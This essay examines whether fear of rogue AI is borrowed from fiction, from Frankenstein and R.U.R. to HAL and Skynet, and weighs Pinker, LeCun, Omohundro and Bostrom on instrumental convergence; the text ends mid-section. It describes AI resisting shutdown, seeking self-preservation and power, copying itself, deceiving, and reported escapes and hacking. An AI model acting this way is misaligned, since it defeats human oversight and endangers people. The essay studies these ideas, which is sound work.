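# Public fear of rogue AI and the influence of fiction

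## The rogue machine story and the fears it is said to cause

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do things for which people need intelligence, such as holding a conversation or proving a theorem. Many people expect that a powerful enough AI would want to keep running, would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, and might try to rule. Films are an obvious possible source of this idea. Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) discussed killer AI in *Cineplexity*, a film discussion from the American broadcaster NPR, under a title that ends "Hollywood saw it coming". That title treats the films as a forecast. A sceptic would say that people expect a machine revolt because Hollywood has shown them so many.

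A rogue machine story is a plot in which an intelligence turns on the people who made it, usually to survive or to rule. In the standard version, someone builds a machine, it becomes conscious and starts acting on its own, its makers get scared and try to shut it off, and it revolts. Few of the famous examples follow all these steps, and the machines in them have quite different goals.

### What the machines want

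In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818), the young scientist Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life and abandons it. The creature learns to speak by watching a family through a chink in a wall, and hopes to win their affection. It pulls a girl out of a river, and a man shoots it. After strangling Victor's young brother, it asks Victor for a mate and promises to disappear with her into the wilds of South America. "I am malicious because I am miserable," it tells him. It does not want to rule anyone, and after Victor dies at the end of the novel, it goes off to die. The fear of wider destruction in the book is Victor's. He worries that the "joint wickedness" of two such creatures "might desolate the world".

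Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, extended the worry to machines. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, Butler (1863) applies the theory of evolution to clocks and steam engines. He argues that machines improve much faster than animals because people choose the better ones and build on them, and that machines will in time be the superior race. They will have no ambition or wants. They will keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs, and will treat them kindly because machines will need people to feed and mend them. Butler even supposes that mankind will be better off, yet he then calls for the immediate destruction of every machine on earth. It is hard to say how much of this is a joke, but his stated objection is to servitude, even if the machines are kind.

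Retellings tend to leave this out. Pessimists Archive, in *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, describes the successors Butler foresaw as "hostile creatures", which is nearly the opposite of what he wrote. SF Encyclopedia's *Frankenstein Monster* (2018) notes that in common speech the phrase now means a monster that turns on its creator, although the creature in Shelley's novel begins as a gentle soul.

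The first of these machines to want power is Radius, a robot in Čapek's (1920) play *R.U.R.*, which brought the word "robot" into English. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers who resemble human beings. Radius smashes the statues in the manager's house and refuses to work. Helena, the manager's wife, wants to save him from the stamping mill, where the factory grinds up faulty robots, but he tells her to send him there. He would rather die than serve, and he tells her, "I want to be master over people."

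Čapek attributes this change of temper to the factory's scientist, Dr Gall, who secretly altered a few hundred robots, chiefly by raising their "irritability". Helena had begged him to give the robots souls, hoping that more human robots would hate people less. When the robots have killed everyone except one old builder, Radius tells him that "slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings". Survival becomes the robots' main concern only at this point, because they cannot reproduce, Helena has burnt the formula for making them, and none will be left within twenty years.

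The threat of shutdown becomes central in the story of HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). After HAL reports a fault that the crew cannot find, two astronauts go where it cannot hear them and discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips and kills all but one of the crew. *2001: A Space Odyssey (1968)*, a web essay at the University of Southern California, calls HAL arguably the most influential homicidal AI in film history.

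*Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in "2001"?*, by The Take, explains that the cause of HAL's breakdown is disputed. Kubrick told an interviewer in 1969 that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" because it could not accept evidence that it was fallible. In that account, HAL suffers from something like wounded pride. Early drafts of the script and the sequel *2010* (1984) point instead to a conflict between HAL's basic programming and an order from officials on Earth to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. Neither account attributes the breakdown to a desire to survive, though HAL does act to save itself once the astronauts plan to disconnect it.

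In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a film based on a novel by D. F. Jones, the machine does what its makers asked. The American government gives a computer, Colossus, sole control of its nuclear missiles so that human weakness cannot start or lose a war. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, demands a connection to it, and launches missiles when the two governments cut the connection. It then announces that it will run the world, because its purpose is still to prevent war and it has concluded that people are the obstacle.

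*The Terminator* (1984) gave the plot the form that most people would now recognise. A soldier from the future explains that Skynet, a computer network built for America's defence, judged the whole human race to be the enemy and set off a nuclear war. James Cameron's sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), adds that Skynet's operators were alarmed at how quickly it was learning and tried to turn it off. Skynet responded by firing on Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack would destroy them.

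Of these six, only HAL and Skynet kill because somebody intends to switch them off. The others want company, mastery, or peace on their own terms, except Butler's machines, which want nothing. If the public learned from fiction that an AI would fight to stay on, it learned this mostly from later works, a handful of very famous films.

### Asimov's complaint

Isaac Asimov, the American biochemist and science fiction writer, was tired of the plot before any of those films existed. In his introduction to *The Complete Robot* (1982), he sorted the robot stories of his youth into two classes. The larger was "Robot-as-Menace", and he recalled that these stories "palled dreadfully". In the other, "Robot-as-Pathos", cruel humans mistreated lovable robots.

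Asimov also named the fear he saw behind the menace stories. He called it the "Frankenstein complex", a term that SF Encyclopedia traces to his March 1947 story "Little Lost Robot". It means the dread that an artificial being will punish its maker for the impiety of making it. It differs from the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. Robohub points out in *The Original I, Robot Had a Frankenstein Complex* that the Frankenstein complex concerns what people believe about intelligent robots, whatever the robots look like.

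Asimov thought the fear was irrational. He saw robots as artefacts, and people build safety into artefacts, such as hilts on knives and insulation on wires. The equivalent in his fiction is the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two. Asimov's robots try to survive because their designers want them to, but the designers ranked survival below human safety and obedience.

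Asimov's optimism is more limited than it looks. "Little Lost Robot" is about a robot whose makers have weakened its First Law, and by the end it is ready to attack the heroine. Asimov accepted that a badly designed robot could be dangerous, but he rejected the assumption that every robot must be, as a sort of punishment.

In 1964 Asimov complained that the pulp magazines knew only one plot, in which robots "were created and destroyed their creator", and presented himself as the writer who broke with it. SF Encyclopedia finds this "a trifle disingenuous", since Eando Binder's "I, Robot" of January 1939 and several older stories had already shown robots in a good light. Binder's robot, Adam Link, finds a copy of *Frankenstein* and, as Robohub retells it, suddenly understands why everyone treats him so badly. The theory that people fear machines because of a story they have heard was therefore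 already a plot device in the pulp magazines by 1939.

### What popular films contain

A few classics are a poor guide to what audiences mostly see. For a wider view, Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, roboticists at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, went through 134 popular titles for *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (2021). Nearly all were films, and all scored above 5 on the ratings site IMDb. The researchers listed 108 robots from these titles, counting bodiless programs such as HAL as robots.

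They tagged each robot themselves for its job, appearance, gender, intelligence and overall behaviour. Behaviour could be good, evil, both, neutral or that of a mere tool. Intelligence had four levels. At the lowest level, a person operates the machine by hand. At the second, the machine can carry out a mission under uncertainty. At the third, it makes decisions according to circumstances, and at the highest, it is self-aware and governs itself.

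Saffari and colleagues found that film-makers are less interested in robots of limited intelligence, perhaps because the dramatic problems between people and machines arise only at higher levels of intelligence. Robots on the upper two levels come to see themselves as living things and want to survive. In their account, this can lead to war when a machine decides that it must destroy some or all people to survive or develop further. They cite *2001* as an example of killing to survive and *I, Robot* (2004) as an example of killing to develop. However, the robot child in *A.I.* (2001) also wants to survive and does not lead a revolt.

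They did not count how many of the plots turn on self-awareness or a wish to survive, so the study does not show how common the full rogue machine story is. The nearest figure is for loyalty among the 59 robots that were servants or assistants, of which 49 stayed loyal to their owners and ten did not. In 15% of the films, a robot begins in service and leaves it during the story, but that group includes the mild hero of *Bicentennial Man* (1999). Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) remark in passing in *Position*, a paper against inflated claims for AI, that media portrayals lean towards robots that threaten mankind, but most of the robot servants in this study were loyal.

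The figure has several limitations. Killers such as the T-1000 of *Terminator 2* are classed as soldiers, a separate category from servants. Each robot counts equally, however many people saw its film. The sample is overwhelmingly English-language and recent, with about a third of the titles released in the last five years it covers and fewer than 6% before 1980. It omits *Colossus*, while six of its 108 entries come from the *Terminator* series. The tagging describes only the films, so Saffari and colleagues are inferring viewers' attitudes when they write that audiences expect a self-aware robot to want to live.

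### What there is to fear

People who fear AI may fear any of several things, and *R.U.R.* contains them all. The simplest is a machine with hostile motives, such as Radius, who hates his makers and wants to rule them.

A machine may also harm people through indifference, because they are in its way or because its task leaves no room for them. Something like this happens in the play well before the revolt. So many robots are at work that people have become unnecessary and women have stopped bearing children, though no robot intended this.

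Another fear is misuse, where the danger comes from the people who control the machines, so even perfectly obedient robots would not be safe. In Čapek's play, governments buy robots as soldiers, and robot troops kill more than seven hundred thousand civilians in an occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders.

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues ends its makers or users did not intend. The term covers both hostile and indifferent machines but excludes misuse, in which the system does what its user wants. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Hostility, indifference and misuse could each cause a catastrophe of that scale, or far less harm. Frankenstein's creature, for example, is very hostile but kills only a few people. Butler's benevolent machines do bring about an existential catastrophe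 under this definition, even though everybody lives and most live well.

People see AI as a moral threat when they think it is wrong in itself, or that it damages human dignity, responsibility or relationships, whether or not it endangers anyone's survival. In R.U.R., with the robots at the gates, Gall curses old Europe for teaching them to fight and says it was a crime to make soldiers of them. The builder Alquist answers, "It was a crime to make Robots." Helena's old servant Nana, who thinks all such inventions "an offense to the Lord", would agree with him. Their objection would hold even if every robot stayed docile, so neither an off switch nor the Three Laws could answer it. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should be stopped may share Nana's view and have no opinion about what the machines would do.

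There are three main views of how the rogue machine story relates to these fears. The first is that the fear comes from fiction, and people expect an AI to seek survival and power because that is what AIs do in stories. Curtin (2026), in *Apocalypse Delayed*, blames *Terminator 2* in particular for making it harder for experts to give a sober account. The second is that the concern has grounds outside fiction, since a system with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running (the thesis of instrumental convergence). The third is that AI may well do great harm but films depict the wrong danger. Caltech computer scientist Yisong Yue, quoted by Curtin, expects the harm to come about in a way that is nothing like the movies.

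## The view that the fear is borrowed from fiction

Jensen Huang, CEO of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios in July 2026 that policymakers should not let "science fiction" drive AI policy. He called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". Hong (2026) reports these remarks in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*, alongside a September post in which President Trump called AI takeover a hoax. Hong also points out that Nvidia sells more chips if AI development continues at full speed.

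Someone who dismisses a worry as science fiction may mean that the worry is unoriginal, that people hold it because of stories they have seen, or that storytellers have projected human drives onto machines that have none. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and each needs different evidence, but many critics make at least two of them together.

### An old tale

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, calls current fears of runaway AI "permutations on one of the oldest myths in history", in which people play God with their technology and it gets out of hand. He grants, though, that these fears go beyond Skynet, Frankenstein's monster and the Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend.

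In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) traces the fear of AI to older stories. In Greek myth, the gods tortured Prometheus for bringing fire to mankind. Later came *Frankenstein*, which Andreessen describes as the story of a technology for eternal life that rises up and tries to destroy us, though Shelley's novel is not much like this. Now, he jokes, no newspaper story about AI panic is complete without a red-eyed robot from the *Terminator* films. He adds that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker places the fear of AI in a genre he calls tech prophecy, meaning dark warnings, in the manner of the Old Testament, that people will be punished for the decadence of their age.

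The record of earlier alarms gives the charge some force, though the age of a fear is little evidence by itself. *Apocalypse AI* (Shermer, 2017) puts the historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions at zero per cent. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang told the podcaster Ezra Klein much the same about people who predict AI doom: "Their track record is literally horrible." James A. Lewis, of the Washington think tank CSIS, gives examples in its *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. The *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, and writers in the early 1970s thought that the earth, which now has eight billion people, could not sustain four billion.

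No prediction of the end of the world has come true, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to record one that did. Anyone counting will find zero, whether such predictions are usually silly or often nearly right. Predictions of lesser disasters are a fairer test, and their record is more mixed than Lewis suggests. He counts a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions as a failure. A pandemic followed almost at once and, by Lewis's own figure, killed seven million people.

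The selection of examples is also a problem. Andreessen relies on the Pessimists Archive, which collects old panics about new technology. Because the archive is a collection of mistaken fears, it cannot show how often fears are mistaken. Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive.

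Sceptics have also made claims about AI, and two of Pinker's have not aged well. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, described progress in AI as "hype-defyingly slow" and expected plenty of time to add safeguards along the way. Three years later, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he knew of no project to build an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, and thought the concept barely coherent.

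Past false alarms are a fair reason to initially doubt any confident prediction of doom. But they are not evidence about AI in particular, and Andreessen himself concedes that a moral panic does not mean there is nothing to worry about.

### Stories as the cause

Where an idea first appeared is a separate question from why people believe it. Pinker addresses the second in an interview with Big Think, where he says that the argument for an inevitable takeover by superintelligent computers "comes from Prometheus and Pandora myths". A blogger at West Coast Stat Views proposes a more recent source in *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026). Arthur C. Clarke, who later co-wrote *2001*, published the short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" in *Playboy* in January 1965. It is an early example of a plot in which a superintelligence emerges once a system becomes complex enough, complete with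 vengefulness, a need to dominate and an overpowering survival instinct. The blogger calls this "equal parts anthropomorphism and narrative necessity" and accepts it in a story, but sees a problem in rich and powerful people now believing it.

Lewis thinks films about nuclear war contributed most to the fear of AI. He argues that many such films after 1945, including *On the Beach*, *Dr. Strangelove* and even *Godzilla*, taught audiences that uncontrolled science puts humanity at risk, and that people now apply this lesson to AI.

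*Skynet on the Brain*, a Substack essay, explains the fear through the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. A metal skeleton stepping through fire is an example from film that comes to mind very easily. On this account, films had already primed people to panic, and chatbots triggered the panic once they became good enough.

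Some critics extend the claim to experts. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in Andrew Ng's AI newsletter The Batch, the writer wonders why people who know the field describe takeover scenarios "based less on science than science fiction". Jaron Lanier suggests an answer in an essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's *There Is No A.I* page. He writes that computer scientists of recent decades grew up on *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and that such works have become an almost religious mythology in tech culture. If he is right, agreement among worried experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because they did not form their views fully independently.

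These writers offer no survey or experiment to support the causal claim, and there are other explanations for the fear. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry, which he thinks imposed the story on everyone else. Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, also doesn't believe in the apocalypse, but he traces the current version of the scenario to several episodes in which AI systems escaped their developers' control and went on hacking sprees. Lewis blames the internet and a loss of faith in democratic government alongside the nuclear films he cites. Butler got his version of the fear from Darwin.

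If films can make people believe in a danger, they can also make people scoff at it. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of reasons for dismissing the danger from AI, Yampolskiy (2021) suspects many AI researchers of "Terminator-aversion", or associating any mention of AI risk with Hollywood. He quotes a 2009 panel of AAAI, a scientific society for AI, which was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The panel may have had good reasons for its doubts, but its report grouped futurists with science-fiction authors. A researcher who rejects an idea because novelists like it is letting fiction decide the matter, as is a filmgoer who believes it because of a film.

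### Human drives in a machine

The charge of projection has more substance than the other two because it concerns machines as well as the people who fear them. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this charge in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019).

Zador and LeCun find a rule in science fiction that a clever enough computer "will do whatever it must to survive", which will probably include ruling over people. They think this rule confuses intelligence with the drives that accompany it in animals. Natural selection gave animals intelligence because it helped them survive and breed, so in animals intelligence and the survival instinct come together. In primates, intelligence also helped individuals win rank. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct by default, and their intelligence "can serve whatever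 goals we set for it".

Zador and LeCun cite elephants as evidence that intelligence and the urge to dominate do not always go together. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males, who are presumably no more intelligent, fight over mates. Zador and LeCun suspect that testosterone explains the urge to dominate better than intelligence does.

Pinker had made nearly the same argument in 2015. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and he holds that the goal has to come from somewhere else. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes, and people who expect a robot coup are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In the *Popular Science* article he compares them to someone who worries that because jet planes have surpassed eagles at flying, they will one day swoop down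 and seize our cattle. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) applies the argument to chatbots and argues that tales in which AI develops a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

Andreessen goes much further than Pinker and LeCun, who accept that a machine can have goals and ask which ones it would have. He calls the idea of an AI deciding to kill people a "category error" because, in his view, AI is mathematics and code, is not alive, and so wants nothing. Jacobs points out that a few pages earlier in the same essay, Andreessen promised every child an AI tutor with infinite patience and infinite compassion. If those words only describe how the tutor behaves, then "hostile" could describe how another system behaves, without anyone having to settle whether either system is alive.

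An essay about HAL 9000 on the website Human Progress addresses the usual reply to this argument, that instrumental convergence would lead a machine to resist shutdown even without an evolved instinct. The essayist thinks the reply confuses two meanings of "goal". An animal's goals persist from one situation to the next because it evolved to stay alive, whereas a chess program's "goal" is to win one game, and it doesn't resist being switched off a move before checkmate. The essayist wants designers to give more powerful systems similarly limited goals, which apply only while the system is running and only until someone gives it other instructions. The essayist would even drop Asimov's Third Law, arguing that nobody should program a machine to protect its own existence.

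The argument is weak because it relies on the word "should", and good advice to designers isn't evidence that they will follow it or know how to. Zador and LeCun take a similar step when they write of "whatever goals we set", as if setting a goal were easy. People who worry about misalignment doubt that it is.

Pinker considers the worry about misalignment, in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town because nobody mentioned the town. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they assume that people are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge untested, and that the machine is clever enough to rewire brains but too dim to see what its makers meant. The point about testing is reasonable, though it depends on how careful people will be. The point about the machine's dimness is hard to reconcile with Pinker's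 own principle that being smart is different from wanting something. By that principle, a machine could understand what its makers meant and still pursue something else. Yampolskiy gives roughly this answer.

The projection argument is also stronger against the fear that AI will seek to dominate than against the fear that it will seek to survive. Pinker's favourite example of an advanced intelligence without the urge to conquer is women. The Human Progress essayist quotes this with approval but admits in a footnote that women have a strong instinct for self-preservation and will not let other people tamper with their goals. Those two traits are most of what people worried about AI fear in a machine, even one with no urge to conquer.

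The essayist makes two larger concessions. AI systems that copied themselves and spread beyond human control, like domestic animals gone feral, would face natural selection, and the survivors would likely resist being switched off. The essayist would probably ban self-replicating AI for this reason. Language models also learn from the writing of people, who lie and manipulate, so they can act out deception whether or not they want anything. A machine might then acquire human drives by imitation, without evolution, and a person who saw something human in its behaviour would not simply be projecting.

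### Plots that are too neat

In his 2024 Understanding AI article *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a different complaint, that stories of AI doom are simple in the way film scripts are. But he calls it silly to dismiss a scenario as science fiction, since self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago.

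Lee's example is *The Imitation Game*, a film in which the mathematician Alan Turing and about six colleagues break the German codes after a flash of insight in a bar. In fact, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and refined their methods over months. Lee thinks *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compresses AI progress in the same way. In the book, an AI improves its own design until, perhaps within days or hours, it can take control of the world alone. Lee thinks the real process is more like the work at Bletchley. Meta used older Llama models to filter the training data for Llama 3.1, so AI was already helping to improve AI, but the company's paper still credited 736 people. Lee also expects many copies of any powerful system to exist at once, so people could use some to defend themselves against others.

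This criticism concerns what the scenarios contain, so its strength doesn't depend on whether films influenced Bostrom. It also applies only to scenarios of that kind. Lee acknowledges that other writers, such as Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, expect people to lose control gradually to billions of AI systems. He answers them with a version of the projection argument, writing that real systems are not like people and that Waymo's driving software keeps no plans from one ride to the next. A science chatbot might suggest hacking into someone's data centre to speed up an experiment, he adds, but there would be no reason to give it the power to do so. Hong reports, however, that by autumn 2026 OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

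### What the origin of a belief can prove

In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which countries fight with atomic bombs. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932. A year later he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might run, and he tried to keep his patent secret, partly because Wells had shown him where such a reaction could lead. Szilard's fear was correct, even though it owed much to a novel. Lewis regards nuclear weapons as the only technology that has ever threatened humanity's existence, and they appeared in fiction before anyone built them.

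The genetic fallacy is judging a claim false only because of where the belief in it came from. *Skynet on the Brain* argues at length that the fear of rogue AI is borrowed from fiction but, unusually, then concedes that this does not make the fear unfounded. Asteroids are real even though people told stories about the sky falling. People who worry about rogue AI can commit the same fallacy. Huang profits from selling chips, which is a reason to check what he says about AI, but it does not make him wrong.

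Fictional origins are an especially poor guide to which beliefs about AI are right, because every position has them. Pinker traces the fear of power-hungry machines to Frankenstein and the Golem, and the fear of literal-minded ones to King Midas and the genie with three wishes. The West Coast Stat Views blogger traces both the optimists' hopes of abundance and the pessimists' dread to the same postwar science fiction.

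A related but better argument is what philosophers call a debunking argument. It holds that a belief is unsupported if it rests entirely on a source that would have produced it whether or not it was true. The belief may still be true, just as a thermometer that always reads 20 degrees is sometimes right, but the source provides no evidence for it.

A numerical example shows what such an argument can do. Suppose someone puts the chance of a real danger from rogue AI at 10%, so that the danger is real in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds. Popular killer-robot films make the fear common in nine out of ten worlds, whether or not the danger is real. The fear is then widespread in 90 dangerous worlds and 810 safe ones. Learning that the fear is widespread should therefore leave her estimate unchanged, because 90 out of 900 is still 10%.

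Now suppose she finds evidence that doesn't depend on films, such as an experimental result, and that it would appear in 60% of dangerous worlds and 20% of safe ones. That leaves 54 of her 90 dangerous worlds and 162 of her 810 safe ones, so the chance that she is in a dangerous world is now 54 out of 216, or 25%. The evidence is three times as likely if the danger is real, so her starting odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9. The films don't change how strong this evidence is.

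If someone starts with a 10% estimate that the danger from rogue AI is real, learning that people got their fear from films gives her no reason to go below 10%. That would take evidence that the fear spreads more easily when the danger is unreal. But if she had raised her estimate to 25% because so many people are afraid, and films fully explain the fear, she should return to 10%. If films explain most of the fear but not quite all of it, so that it would be common in 90% of possible worlds where the danger is real and 75% of those where it isn't, then its popularity is weak evidence of danger, and her estimate should rise from 10% to about 12%.

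It is harder to say where the 10% came from. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10% to 20%. Huang objected that this was "not grounded on science", and Scribner points out that Hinton himself calls such figures a "wild guess". If a starting figure is just a feeling produced by films, it is open to the same objection as the popularity of the fear, and whoever holds it needs another basis, which could lead to a lower or higher figure. Huang likewise needs to give a basis for his 0% chance that the world ends in 2030.

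The debunking argument needs two premises, that the fear comes only from stories and that stories would cause it whether or not the danger was real. Andreessen unintentionally undermines the second. He supposes that myths like that of Prometheus have an evolutionary purpose, to make people take the risks of new technology seriously, and he grants that fire can burn down cities. In that case the myths respond to a real danger. But because they encourage fear of every new technology, they are little help in picking out the dangerous ones.

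Anyone who has an argument for fearing rogue AI has more behind the fear than stories. Other people can check the argument's premises, which stay the same whether or not its author loved *The Terminator*. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines such arguments, using several language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview show. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They differ on how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure, and evidence can bear on both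 questions.

Koçak and colleagues looked only at the reasons podcast guests gave, which may not be the ones that first convinced them. Watching many robot films as a child might still affect which arguments a person looks for and finds plausible. Podcast guests with a theory of AI are also unlike most of the public. If someone's only reason for fearing AI is a general sense that machines turn on their makers, the debunking argument works, and that person should give the feeling no weight.

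### Fiction as a forecaster

One reply to the debunking argument is that science fiction has a good record of prediction. In *Thing of Beauty*, a story from 1958, a man enters a machine's drawing in an art competition and wins. In 2022 an image from the AI program Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, and the judges did not realise that a machine had made it. *Current AI harms are also sci-fi*, an online forum post, pairs these two cases. It also matches predictive policing with a 1958 story by Asimov, and biased software with a 1953 comic about robots that discriminate by the colour of their casing. The post criticises people who campaign against present harms that were once science fiction, yet dismiss future dangers as science fiction.

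A commenter on the post replies that people who hold this view have a better argument than the post suggests. In the commenter's reading, they mean that there is no clear sign of the danger yet and no well-understood path to it, so anyone who thinks it is imminent is probably using fiction as a guide to the future. The commenter points out that faster-than-light ships, teleportation and antigravity are as common in science fiction as rebellious robots, and are no closer than they ever were. Pinker lists advances that experts, rather than novelists, wrongly predicted, including nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities.

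Both sides choose examples that suit them. To settle the matter, someone would have to list fiction's predictions fairly and count how many came true, which seems hard to do when a comic about prejudiced robots can pass as a forecast of biased software. Fiction also makes contradictory predictions. Most of the robot servants that Saffari and colleagues tagged stayed loyal, so anyone who trusts Hollywood's foresight should expect mostly loyal machines. It is more useful to ask what would prevent each invention. Faster-than-light travel conflicts with known physics, but a computer that resists shutdown does not. Such a computer is therefore possible, though this doesn't show how likely it is.

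In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn that AI could kill everyone, called the underlying mistake "generalising from fictional evidence". A real event is a sample, however small, of what happens in the world, but a scene in a film is there because a writer wanted it. James Cameron could have made *The Terminator* in a world where AI was perfectly safe, so in the example above, the film by itself gives no reason to change the 10% figure.

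This counts against anyone who cites films as a warning, as the title of NPR's discussion of killer AI does. It also counts against the defense of *Frankenstein* in *Skynet on the Brain* as "compressed cultural wisdom" about technology that outruns the institutions meant to govern it. The lesson may be sound, but the evidence for it has to come from real technologies.

The objection that a view comes from fiction counts equally against people who take comfort from fiction. Zador and LeCun cite Asimov's First Law, a device from short stories, just before they conclude that people are unlikely to end up controlled by machines. In Popular Science, Pinker writes that the real world gets in the way of many digital apocalypses, but his first example is HAL, which "Dave disables" with a screwdriver in a film, where the script determines what works.

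## The view that the concern has grounds outside fiction

In 1951, when only a handful of electronic computers existed, the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people would have to expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this in a timeline of early ideas about the danger. Turing compared the outcome to *Erewhon* (1872), the novel in which Samuel Butler reworked his letter about machines and evolution, so fiction was part of the discussion from the start. Turing also supported his prediction by arguing that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

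Those reasons suggest that machines would be able to take control, but they don't explain why a machine would try. Over the next few decades, the best-known writers on the danger didn't really explain it either.

### Danger from obedient machines

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), thought a machine could be dangerous just by doing its job. His 1960 paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, describes draughts programs that learned from past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours. He expected such machines to act faster than people could understand them, so that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He imagines a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. The owner can switch it off, but it bankrupts him with unsaleable stock before he learns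 that he should have done so six months earlier.

Wiener draws on fiction more than anyone else in this tradition. He takes Butler's prediction of machine dominance seriously, and he retells the stories of the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie and the fisherman, and "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation after his son dies in factory machinery. But none of these stories contains a machine that rebels, and Wiener mostly uses them to illustrate magic that follows instructions literally. His bottle factory example makes the same point without magic, so his argument doesn't depend on the stories. Wiener advises checking, before starting a machine that nobody can easily interrupt, that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

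I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, reached a similar view. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he predicted that a good enough machine would design a better one and set off an "explosion", which could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". In a 1965 paper, he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces the passage, in which Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

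Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. The novelist Vernor Vinge quotes this forecast in *Technological Singularity* but complains that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge thinks such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

### A reason to stay switched on

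The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will try to protect themselves, protect their goals from modification and acquire resources. When he presented the paper, his example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot tries to stop people from switching it off because that would prevent it from playing. It also breaks into other computers to copy itself, and it steals resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, compares it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows the logic, but that people at some of his lectures stood up, red in the face, to object.

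Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the thesis that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources.

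Bostrom pairs this with the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. An AI could be far more intelligent than any person and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Pinker starts from nearly the same premise, that being smart is different from wanting something, but concludes that there is little to fear. Bostrom concludes that even the sand-counting AI would, in many situations, have a reason to get rid of anyone who might interfere.

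By this time, people making the argument were citing science fiction mainly as a bad example. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky on old pulp magazine covers, which showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive, and Bostrom warns against making the same mistake about machines. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, dismisses the idea that robots would rebel out of resentment as "the stuff of science fiction". It considers conflict over scarce resources more plausible, because people need those resources to live and an AI might use them for something else.

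### The argument step by step

Applied to an off switch, the argument needs five premises:

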